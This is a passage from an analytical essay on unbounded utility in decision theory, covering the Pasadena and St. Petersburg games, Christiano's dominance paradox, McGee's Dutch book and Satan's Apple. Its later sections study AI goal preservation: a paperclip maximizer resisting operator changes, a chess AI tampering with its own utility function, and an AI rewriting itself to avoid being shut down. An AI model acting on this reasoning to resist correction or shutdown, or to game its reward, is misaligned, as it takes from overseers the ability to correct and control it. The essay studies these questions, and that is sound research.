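Suppose the agent uses its current, unbounded utility function to decide whether to adopt a bounded one. Rewriting itself and then following the new program is also a policy, so de Blanc's theorem applies to it too. If utility is unbounded in both directions, the expected utilities of keeping the current function and of rewriting it are both undefined. For a paperclip maximizer, both are infinite, because a paperclip count can't fall below zero. In either case, the agent's rule can't rank the two options.

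The table above can represent this choice. Suppose hypothesis k yields 3ᵏ paperclips, but only if the agent keeps its goals when k is odd or rewrites them when k is even, perhaps because rival simulators reward different things. Each option then has an infinite expected number of paperclips. The advantage of keeping over rewriting is 3 paperclips under the first hypothesis, −9 under the second, 27 under the third, and so on, as in the table.

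A real machine would still act, based on the hypotheses it had time to evaluate. After 13 hypotheses, it would find that keeping expected-value maximization was better by about 117 paperclips, and it would leave itself alone. After 14, it would find that rewriting itself was better by about 175. With more computing power, it would reverse its verdict more often, and by a larger margin each time.

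Its designers might instead have included a default, such as leaving the code unchanged, for cases in which no option ranks highest. The agent would then stay fanatical only because of that default. It would be reflectively stable in one sense, but its rule would give it no reason to resist an operator who wanted to change it, because resisting would not have a higher expected value than giving in.

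### Thinner tails

Unbounded utility causes divergence only if extreme outcomes are likely enough. If the hypotheses in the table had probabilities of 3 × 4⁻ᵏ instead of 2⁻ᵏ, each contribution would be a quarter smaller in absolute value than the one before. The option's expected utility would then be 9/7, regardless of the order in which the agent added the terms.

If a prior's tails are thin enough to give every option a finite expected value, those values stay finite as the agent learns, because evidence that had probability q can multiply the expected size of the payoffs by at most 1/q. Mixing finitely many such options also gives a finite expected value. An agent with such a prior could therefore keep its linear utility and still rank every option it thinks it has.

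But de Blanc's theorem restricts which priors can make expected values converge. The agent has to exclude some computable worlds or make its probabilities fall so fast that no positive computable function stays below them. It also has to lower the probabilities of the worlds with the largest payoffs in particular, as the leverage penalty does for some hypotheses, so its beliefs depend on its values. For an agent that cared about the square of the number of paperclips, the new probabilities would be too high, since 4⁻ᵏ × 9ᵏ grows without limit.

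Even with a thin-tailed prior, the agent can't rank the Pasadena game. It avoids this problem by being certain that it will never face one. It also remains a fanatic, because its utility is still linear. An agent that began with Solomonoff's prior would have no reason to switch to a thin-tailed one, because it can't use its rule to evaluate that rewrite either.

### Comparing options by their differences

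The agent could keep its prior and ask only how much better one option is than another. Nover and Hájek's Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game for every sequence of coin tosses. Neither game has an expected value, but it would be odd not to prefer Altadena.

Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory gets this right. In the version that Wilkinson discusses, the agent orders each option's outcomes from worst to best and averages the gaps between the options' outcomes at each percentile. For Altadena and Pasadena the gap is always 1, so Altadena is better by 1. The theory also ranks the two cereals as equally good, and it favours saving a child's life when doing so doesn't change the chances for the distant future.

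It can't compare the Pasadena game with a sure 100 units, because the average gap between them is the game's undefined expectation minus 100. It also can't compare options that give different chances of reaching a future with very heavy tails on both sides. Wilkinson's example is an attempt to reduce the risk of human extinction. An agent's decision to rewrite its goals could easily be another, because a bounded successor would probably pursue remote possibilities less eagerly.

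Kenny Easwaran's weak expectation can value some games that have no expected value, using the figure that the average winnings would almost certainly approach over many plays. For the Pasadena game this is about 0.69, well below a sure 100. However, Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified version of the game to argue that this figure can be a very poor guide to a single play. In Wilkinson's model of the distant future, the average never settles on a figure.

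The theory that Wilkinson favours removes an equal small probability from the best and worst ends of the comparison, averages what is left, and takes the limit as the removed probability goes to zero. It ranks the options in all his cases, though it violates the independence axiom. It also leads to even more extreme choices, because it implies that the slightest increase in the chance of a heavy-tailed future that leans towards the good is better than any finite sure benefit.

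Even this theory doesn't settle the choice between keeping and rewriting in the example. As the slivers shrink, the option that comes out ahead keeps switching, and the margins grow without limit.

### Stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes a rule that doesn't use expected values: an agent may choose any option that no alternative stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every payoff level, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better chance. This rules out Pasadena when Altadena is available. Neither Pasadena nor a sure 100 units dominates the other, so the agent may choose either.

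On its own, the rule would allow someone to prefer a 51 percent chance of saving 10 lives to a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000, which seems far too permissive. Tarsney answers that an agent who cares about the total value in the world is also unsure how much value there is apart from its own choice, and this uncertainty can make one option dominate another that it otherwise wouldn't.

Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take a gamble with even chances of saving two lives and causing one death. For any target for the world's total value, winning makes the world reach the target if the background total falls short by no more than two lives. Losing makes the world miss the target if the background total exceeds it by less than one life. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so if the agent's uncertainty about the background total is spread out enough, the gamble improves the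 chance of reaching any given target.

Tarsney calculates how closely this rule matches expected value when the agent is 95 percent sure that the background lies within 500 lives of zero. Suppose a gamble has a 50 percent chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. It has positive expected value if the chance of saving them exceeds 25 percent, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance exceeds about 25.2 percent. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead, it has positive expected value above 0.025 percent, but it dominates doing nothing only above about 0.3 percent, which is twelve times as high. The rule therefore gives an agent more freedom to decline long shots.

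Which long shots an agent must take depends on the scale of its background uncertainty. If that scale is a billion lives, a long shot with much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success can't dominate saving one life for sure, however large the prize. The agent could then turn away the stranger whose promise it believes with credence 10⁻²⁰. But if the scale were 10²⁵ units, giving up five units for his promise of 10³⁰ could be dominant, and the agent would then have to accept the deal. Tarsney expects the right scale for uncertainty about the whole universe to be much larger than a billion lives.

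Tarsney's theorems cover lotteries with finitely many prizes, but the choice between keeping and rewriting has infinitely many. In the example, keeping gives a 1/6 chance of at least 27 paperclips, while rewriting gives 1/12. For at least 81 paperclips, rewriting still gives a 1/12 chance, but keeping gives only 1/24. The option with the better chance switches again at every larger prize, so neither dominates the other. Background uncertainty can obscure this pattern among the smaller prizes, but it continues among the larger ones. Tarsney's rule therefore permits the agent to keep its goals or rewrite them, and which it does again depends on the machine's default.

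## A lottery that is better than every prize it can pay

An agent can use dominance to rank some options whose expected values are undefined, such as the Altadena and Pasadena games. But dominance also creates problems if the agent's utility is unbounded. The standard example is the St. Petersburg lottery, an eighteenth-century puzzle in which every prize is finite but the expected prize is infinite.

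A lottery ticket pays 2ⁿ dollars if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n: $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected payout, and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected payout is infinite.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, ask what the ticket is worth to an agent that values money linearly. A lesser ticket that pays nothing if the coin takes more than n tosses has an expected value of n dollars. The full ticket never pays less and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n dollars, whatever n is. But it isn't worth an infinite amount. If the agent had something better than any finite sum (true love is one of their suggestions), it would be foolish to trade it for a ticket that is certain to pay only a finite sum. So nothing the agent could have for certain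 is exactly as good as the ticket.

### Paying to swap a known prize

Michael St. Jules, who writes about ethics, adapted the following money pump from Russell and Isaacs. The agent holds a St. Petersburg ticket, A, and doesn't yet know the result. An honest genie offers to reveal the result, and will pester the agent unless it pays him $50 to go away. The information is free and looks harmless, so the agent listens.

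Suppose ticket A has won $16. The genie offers a new ticket, B, for the $16 plus a $100 fee. The agent values B above any finite amount, so it accepts. It would have accepted after any other result, even a win of $1,048,576.

Before the genie spoke, the agent would have refused to trade A and $100 for B, because both tickets offer the same chances of the same prizes. After hearing the genie, it makes that trade. If it foresees this, it will pay the $50 to stay ignorant, since A minus $50 is better than B minus $100, even though it could listen and keep A without paying anything.

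| What the agent does | What it ends up with | Compared with listening and keeping A |
|---|---|---|
| Listens and swaps | B minus $100 | the same chances of the same prizes, less $100 |
| Pays the genie to go away | A minus $50 | $50 worse in every outcome |

When B's result comes out, the genie can offer a ticket C in exchange for B's prize and another $100, and the agent will accept again.

An agent that pays a million of Pascal's muggers keeps a tiny chance of an enormous profit. The agent that pays the genie $50 to go away gets nothing for it in any outcome, so paying is a mistake by the agent's own standards. The swap is less clearly a mistake, because once the agent knows that A has won $16, it has a 1 in 64 chance of coming out ahead with B.

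The pump works only on an agent that respects dominance as well as expected value. An agent that considered only expected values would find A, A minus $50 and B minus $100 equally good, because all three are infinite. It would avoid the genie's trap, but it also wouldn't object to giving him $50 for nothing in return.

Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to a principle they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. If an agent would prefer B to A after learning any of the possible answers to some question, it should already prefer B to A, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. The agent here would prefer B whatever it learned about A, and A whatever it learned about B. Under the principle, it should therefore prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible. Savage's original sure-thing principle covers only questions with finitely many answers, but Russell and Isaacs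 argue that the best reasons for accepting it support theirs equally well. Suppose a friend with the same values and beliefs as the agent sees A's result and can only give advice. Following that advice seems reasonable. The agent knows in advance that the friend will recommend paying for B whatever the result is, yet without the friend it would keep A.

A real seller would have trouble running this scheme. If the genie could pay at most about a trillion dollars (2⁴⁰), the ticket would be worth only $41, and the agent wouldn't pay $100 for it. But if the agent had even a slight credence that the genie's wealth was unlimited, the expectation would be infinite again. An agent with Solomonoff's prior doesn't even need to buy a ticket, since all its options already have divergent expectations. However, St. Jules concedes that revealing how such an option turns out could take unlimited time and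 memory, and that the agent can't trade away good things that have already happened.

The agent could also protect itself by committing in advance to listen and then keep A. This would avoid both losses without changing its values or beliefs. The commitment would have to be irrevocable, because the agent would want to break it as soon as it heard the result. Russell and Isaacs object that an agent that chooses a strategy at the outset and sticks to it, however bad it comes to look, has given up on decision theory for every choice after the first.

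### A lottery that is better than itself

Commitments are no help with a problem that Christiano raised in 2022, because it involves no trades. He proved that an agent's preferences between lotteries can't satisfy all three of these conditions:

- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless sequence of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, …, each more than twice as good as the one before. An even chance of X₀ or X₁ is better than X₀ for sure, an even chance of X₀ or X₂ is better than X₁ for sure, an even chance of X₀ or X₄ is better than X₂ for sure, and so on.
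- Dominance: replacing every part of a lottery by something better makes the whole lottery better, even if it has infinitely many parts.
- Antisymmetry: if A is better than B, then B is not better than A.

The proof doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. It uses a lottery much like the St. Petersburg lottery:

X∞ = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

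Here ½X₀ means a half chance of X₀. Regrouping the terms gives another description of the same lottery:

X∞ = ½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₄) + …

In this version, the chances of X₀ are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which still add up to 1/2. X₁ still has a chance of 1/4, X₂ a chance of 1/8, and so on.

For example, let X₀ be no paperclips, and let X₁, X₂, X₄ and X₈ be 1, 3, 9 and 27 paperclips.

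| Weight | Part of the original lottery | Part of the regrouped lottery | Average of the regrouped part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 for sure | even chance of 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 for sure | even chance of 0 or 3 | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 3 for sure | even chance of 0 or 9 | 4.5 |
| 1/16 | 9 for sure | even chance of 0 or 27 | 13.5 |

Each regrouped part is better than the original part with the same weight, so the regrouped lottery is better than the original by dominance. But they are the same lottery, so X∞ is better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

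An agent that simply calculated expected values would assign X∞ an infinite value under both descriptions, so it would not contradict itself. But it would violate dominance, because it would not prefer a version of the lottery in which every part was better.

Christiano's argument is very close to one by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who derive a similar conflict from a chain of small trades.

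### Prizes of alternating sign

In Christiano's stronger version, outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Each outcome in the sequence is more than twice as important as the last, but in the opposite direction. The lottery is

X±∞ = ½X₁ + ¼X₋₂ + ⅛X₄ + 1/16 X₋₈ + …

The earlier option with payoffs of 3, −9, 27, −81 and so on, whose running total swings back and forth, has this structure. The agent only has to decide whether the option is better or worse than getting zero for sure.

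Suppose it pairs each gain with the loss that follows:

X±∞ = ¾(⅔X₁ + ⅓X₋₂) + 3/16(⅔X₄ + ⅓X₋₈) + …

Within the first pair, 3 is twice as likely as −9, so the average is −1. The next pair averages −9, and later pairs are worse still. Every pair is worse than zero, so the whole lottery seems to be too.

Now suppose the agent sets the prize of 3 aside and pairs each loss with the gain that follows:

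X±∞ = ½X₁ + ⅜(⅔X₋₂ + ⅓X₄) + 3/32(⅔X₋₈ + ⅓X₁₆) + …

The pairs now average 3, 27 and so on. Every part is better than zero, so the lottery seems to be better than zero.

This argument needs only a weak form of dominance, on which a mixture of lotteries is better than an outcome if every lottery in it is better than that outcome, and worse if every one is worse. The agent never has to compare one infinitely good lottery with another. The problem also doesn't depend on close comparisons, since every part averages at least 3 under one grouping and at most −1 under the other.

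If each prize is exactly twice as important as the last (1, −2, 4, −8, …), the contributions are ½ − ½ + ½ − ½ + …, which is half of Mennen's series. If the agent pairs each gain with the next loss, every pair is exactly as good as nothing. If it instead pairs each loss with the next gain, every pair also cancels, but a half chance of winning 1 is left over. The agent must then reject the principle that a mixture of things exactly as good as nothing is itself exactly as good as nothing. Christiano found this even stranger than giving up dominance.

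A pure paperclip maximizer avoids the alternating version because a paperclip count can't fall below zero. An AI that wanted to maximize total happiness minus total suffering would still face it, because that total can be negative.

### Christiano's ways out

The simplest way to avoid both contradictions is to have bounded utility. Christiano favours this but points out that unbounded utility is a fact about what someone wants, so it isn't clear that a person who has it can just reject it.

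Another option is to treat all infinitely good lotteries as equal or incomparable. The agent would then have no reason to prefer receiving an extra dollar in every possible world. It would also have no preference between a 1 percent chance of a St. Petersburg ticket with a 99 percent chance of a billion years of torture, and the same two prospects with the odds reversed. Ignoring small probabilities doesn't preserve dominance, because mixing several lotteries can push some outcome's probability below the threshold and reverse a preference. Bounding utility only from below rules out the alternating lottery but not X∞. Infinite numbers can't supply the missing value, because a prize with an infinite value would be better than a ticket whose prizes are all finite.

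Christiano thought the most appealing option for someone determined to keep unbounded utility was to stop basing choices on probabilities. Such an agent would have preferences about uncertain situations directly, without reducing each one to a lottery and ranking the lotteries. He argued that this might not be so bad, since lotteries are not fundamental features of the world. But he proposed no replacement, and a superintelligence could hardly adopt a rule that nobody has described. He later became somewhat more sympathetic to giving up dominance.

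Several commenters thought Christiano had overlooked a better option, denying that lotteries are closed under infinite mixtures. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires that mixing finitely many of the agent's lotteries gives another lottery the agent can rank, but X∞ is a mixture of infinitely many. The agent might rank all lotteries with finite expected utility, including many with infinitely many outcomes, and regard X∞ as something it will never face. Finite mixtures of these lotteries also have finite expected utility, so the contradiction would not arise.

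Christiano agreed that his proof assumes preferences over every possible probability distribution, and that someone could reject that assumption. He replied that his own expectations about the world already seemed to diverge in the same way as the St. Petersburg lottery, at least for quantities such as the number of happy people. He had come to distrust unbounded utility while working on practical questions, such as how valuable it is to speed up technological progress or how bad a misaligned AI takeover would be. When he made utility proportional to the number of people, he couldn't find a sensible method that gave coherent answers.

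He also considered allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. But if a person could face infinitely many different decisions in life, each with only a few possible results, then the person's parents were choosing among lotteries with infinitely many outcomes when they decided how to raise their child.

The commenters' proposal seems sound for an agent that already has a thin-tailed prior. An agent with Solomonoff's prior would have to change its beliefs first, which it has no reason to do. To keep both dominance and its present beliefs, it needs new values.

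Those values need not be bounded in the ordinary sense. Russell and Isaacs show that their infinite version of the independence axiom rules out any endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last, but still allows some things to be infinitely better than others. An AI could care about proving a theorem above all else and use paperclips only to break ties, as long as each goal had its own bounded scale. It would then give up any number of paperclips for a slightly better chance of a proof. So an agent that made the change this argument supports could still be willing to make some extreme sacrifices.

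### McGee's Dutch book

In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee published a different argument against unbounded utility. It uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and the agent can take any of an endless list of bets on how many tosses this takes. The agent's utility is again linear in dollars.

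| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | | 1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |
| Bet 5 | | | | −46 | 0.03125 |
| All the bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 5 wins $93 if the first tails comes on toss 5, and the list continues in the same way. Bet 1 loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero. Every bet has a positive expected gain, and these gains add up to $2. But whichever toss gives the first tails, the agent wins one bet and loses $1 more than that on the next.

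It is easier to see where the expected gain goes if the agent takes only the first ten bets. It then has a 511 in 512 chance of losing $1, a 1 in 1,024 chance of breaking even and a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069, for an expected gain of about $1.999. Each further bet makes the big win larger and less likely, and when the agent takes all the bets, no big win is left.

Bounded utility blocks this scheme. After the first bet, the agent is always twice as likely to lose as to win, so it needs a prize worth more than twice its stake. The next stake must be bigger than that prize, so an agent with bounded utility eventually runs out of good enough prizes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Trust in Bayes* points out that if utilities are bounded, the expected value of all the bets together equals the sum of their separate expected values. Yudkowsky refused to revise his utility function in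 reply to McGee.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2004) argues that Dutch book arguments fail in infinite cases. An agent that must decide about all the bets at once is choosing between sets of bets. Taking all of them is worse than taking none, and taking the first ten is better than both. No set is best, because the agent can always improve a finite set by adding another bet. Some sets, such as all the odd-numbered bets, have no expected value. Judging each bet favourable therefore doesn't commit the agent to taking them all, and it can avoid the loss by stopping after finitely many.

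Russell and Isaacs also think some unbounded preferences are perfectly sensible. Their Methuselah would give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if it added enough years. McGee also had doubts. If utility is bounded, he wrote, a person should give up a thousand years of happiness starting far enough in the future for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs find both examples troubling for their own view and admit they are not sure what to think.

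### Satan's Apple

An agent with bounded utility can still fall into traps like McGee's bets, as Arntzenius and colleagues show with an example called Satan's Apple. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) gives a version with numbers. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, so that he has offered every piece within two minutes. Eating the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden of Eden, and the expulsion is worth −10 to her.

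Suppose Eve believes that her choice about one piece won't affect her choices about the others. If she is going to take infinitely many other pieces, she will be expelled from the Garden whether or not she takes this one. If she is going to take only finitely many others, taking one more won't get her expelled. Either way, she does better by taking it. She reasons like this every time, eats the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have given her 0.

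Eve's utility never goes above 1 or below −10, so a tighter bound wouldn't help her. Her trouble is that she gains 1 − 1/2ⁿ from taking n pieces, which approaches 1 as n grows, but her utility drops suddenly to −9 if she takes them all. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, note that such agents fall victim to money pumps even though their preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that if no solution works for these agents, money pump arguments are invalid.

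Arntzenius and colleagues think that Eve's problem is that she can't bind herself. If she could irrevocably commit to taking the first ten pieces and no others, she would gain about 0.999 and stay in the Garden. There is no best commitment, since eleven pieces would be slightly better than ten, and so on, but many are good. If she can't bind herself, they say, she is unfortunate but not irrational. To make this more plausible, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. An adviser who can't influence the others should recommend taking the piece, even though they will all regret the result.

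They also split McGee's bets among many people, so that each person risks $1 for a chance to win a little over $2. These people can have bounded utility, as long as it is roughly linear over a few dollars. Each of them expects to gain, and so does the man who sells them the bets.

An agent's beliefs can create a different puzzle, also with small stakes. God is about to pick one of infinitely many planets, and the archangel Gabriel thinks each is equally likely, so each has at most an infinitesimal chance. For every planet n, Satan offers a bet in which Gabriel loses $2 if God picks that planet and otherwise wins 1/2ⁿ dollars. Gabriel accepts all the bets, and he loses more than $1 overall whichever planet God picks. If God picks planet 3, for example, Gabriel loses $2 on that bet and wins $0.875 on the others.

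Gabriel would avoid this problem if his probabilities for the individual planets had to add up to 1, because he then couldn't treat them all as equally likely and would reject at least one of the bets. An agent with Solomonoff's prior also avoids the problem, because it gives some hypotheses much higher probabilities than others. But Arntzenius and colleagues don't think rationality requires probabilities to add up like this, and they say that Gabriel too can take a finite number of bets.

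### When binding is only an excuse

Arntzenius and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a game with only two choices. A random process gives tickets A and B values that are neighbouring powers of two. Unless a ticket is worth $1, the lowest value, the other has a 3/7 chance of being worth twice as much and a 4/7 chance of being worth half as much. If an agent holding A learns that it is worth $4, the agent expects B to be worth about $4.57 and pays a cent to switch. Someone then erases its memory of A's value and tells it that B is worth $8. It now expects A to be worth about $9.14 and pays another cent to switch back, which leaves it with its original ticket and a certain loss of two cents.

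An agent that could bind itself would commit to refusing both switches. Arntzenius and colleagues say that an agent that can't bind itself will lose the two cents without being irrational, since each choice was reasonable at the time. They add that two friends who share their winnings could lose money in the same way if each learned the value of only one ticket. Two copies of an AI in separate rooms could too.

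Russell and Isaacs object that this defence does not depend on infinity. If a sequence of choices can be disastrous without any of them being irrational, an agent that violates Savage's original principle in a finite case has the same excuse. Money pumps would then lose much of their force as arguments for expected utility theory. Russell and Isaacs accept that Eve and McGee's bettor have a better excuse, because every strategy available to them is worse than some other. But the agent facing the genie could have listened and kept ticket A, and no other strategy was better than that.

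Meacham argues against the general principle that a bad result shouldn't count against a decision theory if it affects only agents that can't bind themselves. He also distinguishes binding by an extra option, such as Eve locking the remaining pieces away, from binding by the willpower to carry out a plan. Willpower wouldn't help Eve if she always maximized expected utility, because after ten pieces she would still have a reason to take the eleventh.

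An AI that can rewrite its own code has the extra option of adding an instruction to refuse every piece after the tenth. By its existing values, this would be better than taking them all, so it would make that commitment and leave its utility function unchanged. Whether agents without this ability are irrational matters for decision theory, but not much for predicting what such an AI would do.

The commitment would have to be extremely reliable, though. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that if Eve had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece by mistake, she would almost surely take infinitely many and lose the Garden. An AI's chance of a lapse would have to shrink as the offers continued. If it started at one in ten million and halved with each piece, the chance of any lapse would be at most one in five million.

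## A paperclip maximizer deciding whether to build a bounded successor

An AI that can program itself to refuse Satan's eleventh piece could also program itself to want something else. Suppose a paperclip maximizer knows about the muggers, the genie and the lottery that is better than itself, and is deciding whether to hand everything over to a successor with bounded utility. It still has only its old goal when it chooses, so it will compare the two futures by the expected number of paperclips in each.

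Suppose it thinks there is a 99 percent chance that it can make at most 10⁹ paperclips, and a 1 percent chance that some undiscovered source of metal would let it make 10¹². If it keeps its goals, it expects

0.99 × 10⁹ + 0.01 × 10¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰

paperclips. A successor whose utility stopped rising at 10⁹ would make 10⁹ in either case. There is a 99 percent chance that the rewrite would make no difference, yet by the agent's own count it gives up more than nine tenths of the expected paperclips.

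The successor might not even leave the surplus metal for other paperclip makers. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources indefinitely to recheck that there really are 32.

A bounded successor would forgo fewer paperclips if its utility approached the maximum gradually. With utility x / (x + 10⁹), where x is the number of paperclips, it would never reach its maximum of 1, so it would use the extra metal if it found some. It would differ from its parent only in how it handles risk. Suppose the only way to look for the metal is to stake everything on a search with a 1 percent chance of producing 10¹² paperclips and a 99 percent chance of producing none, while the safe alternative guarantees 10⁹. The parent values the search at 10¹⁰ paperclips, so it prefers to search. The successor values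 the search at just under 0.01 and the safe alternative at 0.5, so it would choose the safe alternative. The parent would count that choice as a loss of nine billion expected paperclips.

The linear parent expects to lose more by building a bounded successor as the long shots get longer. The successor would reject the stranger's promise of 10³⁰ units, which the parent would count as an expected loss of ten billion units. The offers that make a fanatic look foolish to everyone else therefore give the parent its strongest reasons not to build the successor.

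The agent could still build bounded machines as tools, such as a factory controller whose only goal is to fill the day's order, but it wouldn't let such a machine decide which long shots to take.

### Keeping the goal in order to achieve it

Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to act on its present goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008. The argument applies only to final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. A paperclip maximizer would switch from steel to aluminium if aluminium made more paperclips.

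Bostrom allows some exceptions. An agent might change its goals to reassure others who can see them, to satisfy or frustrate others' wishes about its goals, or because it has a final goal about its own goals. It might also drop part of its utility function to save storage, if that part is large and unlikely ever to affect a decision. This last exception gives a linear agent little reason to adopt a ceiling, even if the function's values above 10¹² paperclips will probably never matter. The agent weighs the small probability that they will matter against the size of the prizes, and a ceiling would save almost no storage because "count the paperclips" is already about as short as a utility function can get.

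The mere possibility of being exploited also gives the agent little reason to change. Bostrom points out that an agent with incoherent probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but has little to fear if it doesn't expect to meet one or doesn't bet. Similarly, the agent offered the genie's tickets can commit in advance to keeping ticket A. It loses nothing by doing so, whereas a ceiling would make it give up nearly every long shot it values.

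Building a successor also carries an alignment risk. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI that builds a more capable AI faces the same alignment problem as its human makers. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip AI copies its objective into a stronger machine, but the objective credits each machine only for the paperclips it makes itself, so the new machine eliminates its creator as a rival for resources. This risk gives the agent another reason not to build a successor, though it counts against a new linear successor as much as a bounded one.

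### Three ways to judge one's own future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument for goal preservation into theorems. Whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it evaluates futures in which it has changed, and they define three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future by the utility function it will have by then.
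- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to its own code.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how a rewrite would change its later choices.

Their example is a chess-playing AI that submits its moves as text. Because of a bug, it can also submit a command that makes its utility function return 1, the maximum, whatever happens. The hedonistic agent submits the command because every future would then get a perfect score. Afterwards it has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep getting that score. The ignorant agent doesn't realize that the command would affect its play, so it is indifferent to the command and might submit it by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it would win fewer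 games with the new utility function, so it doesn't submit the command.

Only the realistic agent reasons like the paperclip maximizer above, but a hedonistic paperclip maximizer wouldn't choose a ceiling either. In the chess example, no function can return more than 1 at each step, so a constant 1 is the best possible rewrite. Without that limit, the agent would never find a best function, because a constant googol would beat a constant million, and a constant googolplex would beat both.

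According to the main theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. The central step of the proof is that if a new policy would do worse by that function after some observation the agent might make, adopting it has lower expected utility than keeping the old one. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

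Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an earlier proof for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition, so their agent stays safe even if it breaks ties at random.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a fanatic, because it assumes that utility at each step lies between 0 and 1 and that later steps count for less, which bounds total utility. The central step of the proof doesn't seem to need this bound, and it fits the example with 10⁹ and 10¹² paperclips well enough. But that step does require that expected utilities exist and that some policy is best, and an agent with unbounded utility may meet neither condition.

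Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is at no point irrational, because it no longer has the goal and so isn't failing to pursue a goal of its own. They may be right about rationality, but the paperclip maximizer picks whichever action has the highest expected number of paperclips, and it considers the rewrite while it still wants paperclips. At that point, the expected number is 10⁹ if it rewrites itself and 1.1 × 10¹⁰ if it doesn't. An agent that cared only about paperclips made in the next second, by contrast, would have no use for its goal after that.

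Goal preservation may also be less universal than Bostrom's argument suggests. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a decision-theoretic analysis by Gallow found that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards certain choices, including preserving its desires, but don't guarantee them.

### Yudkowsky's reply to McGee

McGee's endless list of bets seemed to show that people should have bounded utility. Yudkowsky replied that "the utility function is not up for grabs". He wrote that he loves life without any upper limit, and that someone with such values should abandon a decision rule that makes them lose rather than change their values.

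His example doesn't quite show that his utility is unbounded. He says there is no finite number of years N for which he would prefer an 80.0001 percent chance of living N years to an 80 percent chance of living forever plus a 0.0001 percent chance of living a googolplex years. Someone who valued N years at N / (N + 1000) and eternal life at 2 would agree with him about every N, although that person's utility never exceeds 2.

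The slogan describes the paperclip maximizer quite well, except that it would trade its utility function for a better chance of more paperclips. But Yudkowsky was protecting only his values and was willing to give up the rule of maximizing expected value. An agent needs both to be a fanatic, so the maximizer could keep wanting paperclips without limit but stop maximizing their expected number.

But the agent would use its present rule to decide whether to drop that rule. A successor that wanted as many paperclips as possible but ignored 1 percent chances would never stake everything on the search for metal, and the parent would again count that as a loss of nine billion paperclips. Yudkowsky's test for a rule is whether the agents that follow it win, but a fanatic thinks winning means having the highest expected value, even if it almost certainly ends up with nothing.

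### A neighbour that can read its code

A paperclip maximizer can sometimes get more paperclips by changing its goal to care less about them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes one whose programmers will probably turn it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would realize that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites itself to care about their desires as much as about paperclips, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check. It expects to make far more paperclips this way than if it were turned off.

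Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an agent to change its utility function. The agent must expect the change to lead to better outcomes by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of its utility function.

These conditions could lead an agent to adopt a ceiling. Suppose the maximizer shares a galaxy with an equally powerful AI. Peace would give it 10⁹ paperclips, while a surprise attack would have a 1 percent chance of giving it 10¹² and would otherwise leave it with none. The maximizer prefers to attack because that gives it ten times as many paperclips in expectation. If its neighbour can read its utility function, the neighbour will predict the attack and strike first, which might leave the maximizer with 10⁸ paperclips in expectation. A successor with utility x / (x + 10⁹) would prefer peace, and the neighbour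 could see that too. The maximizer therefore builds the bounded successor, because it expects ten times as many paperclips from doing so as from remaining unbounded.

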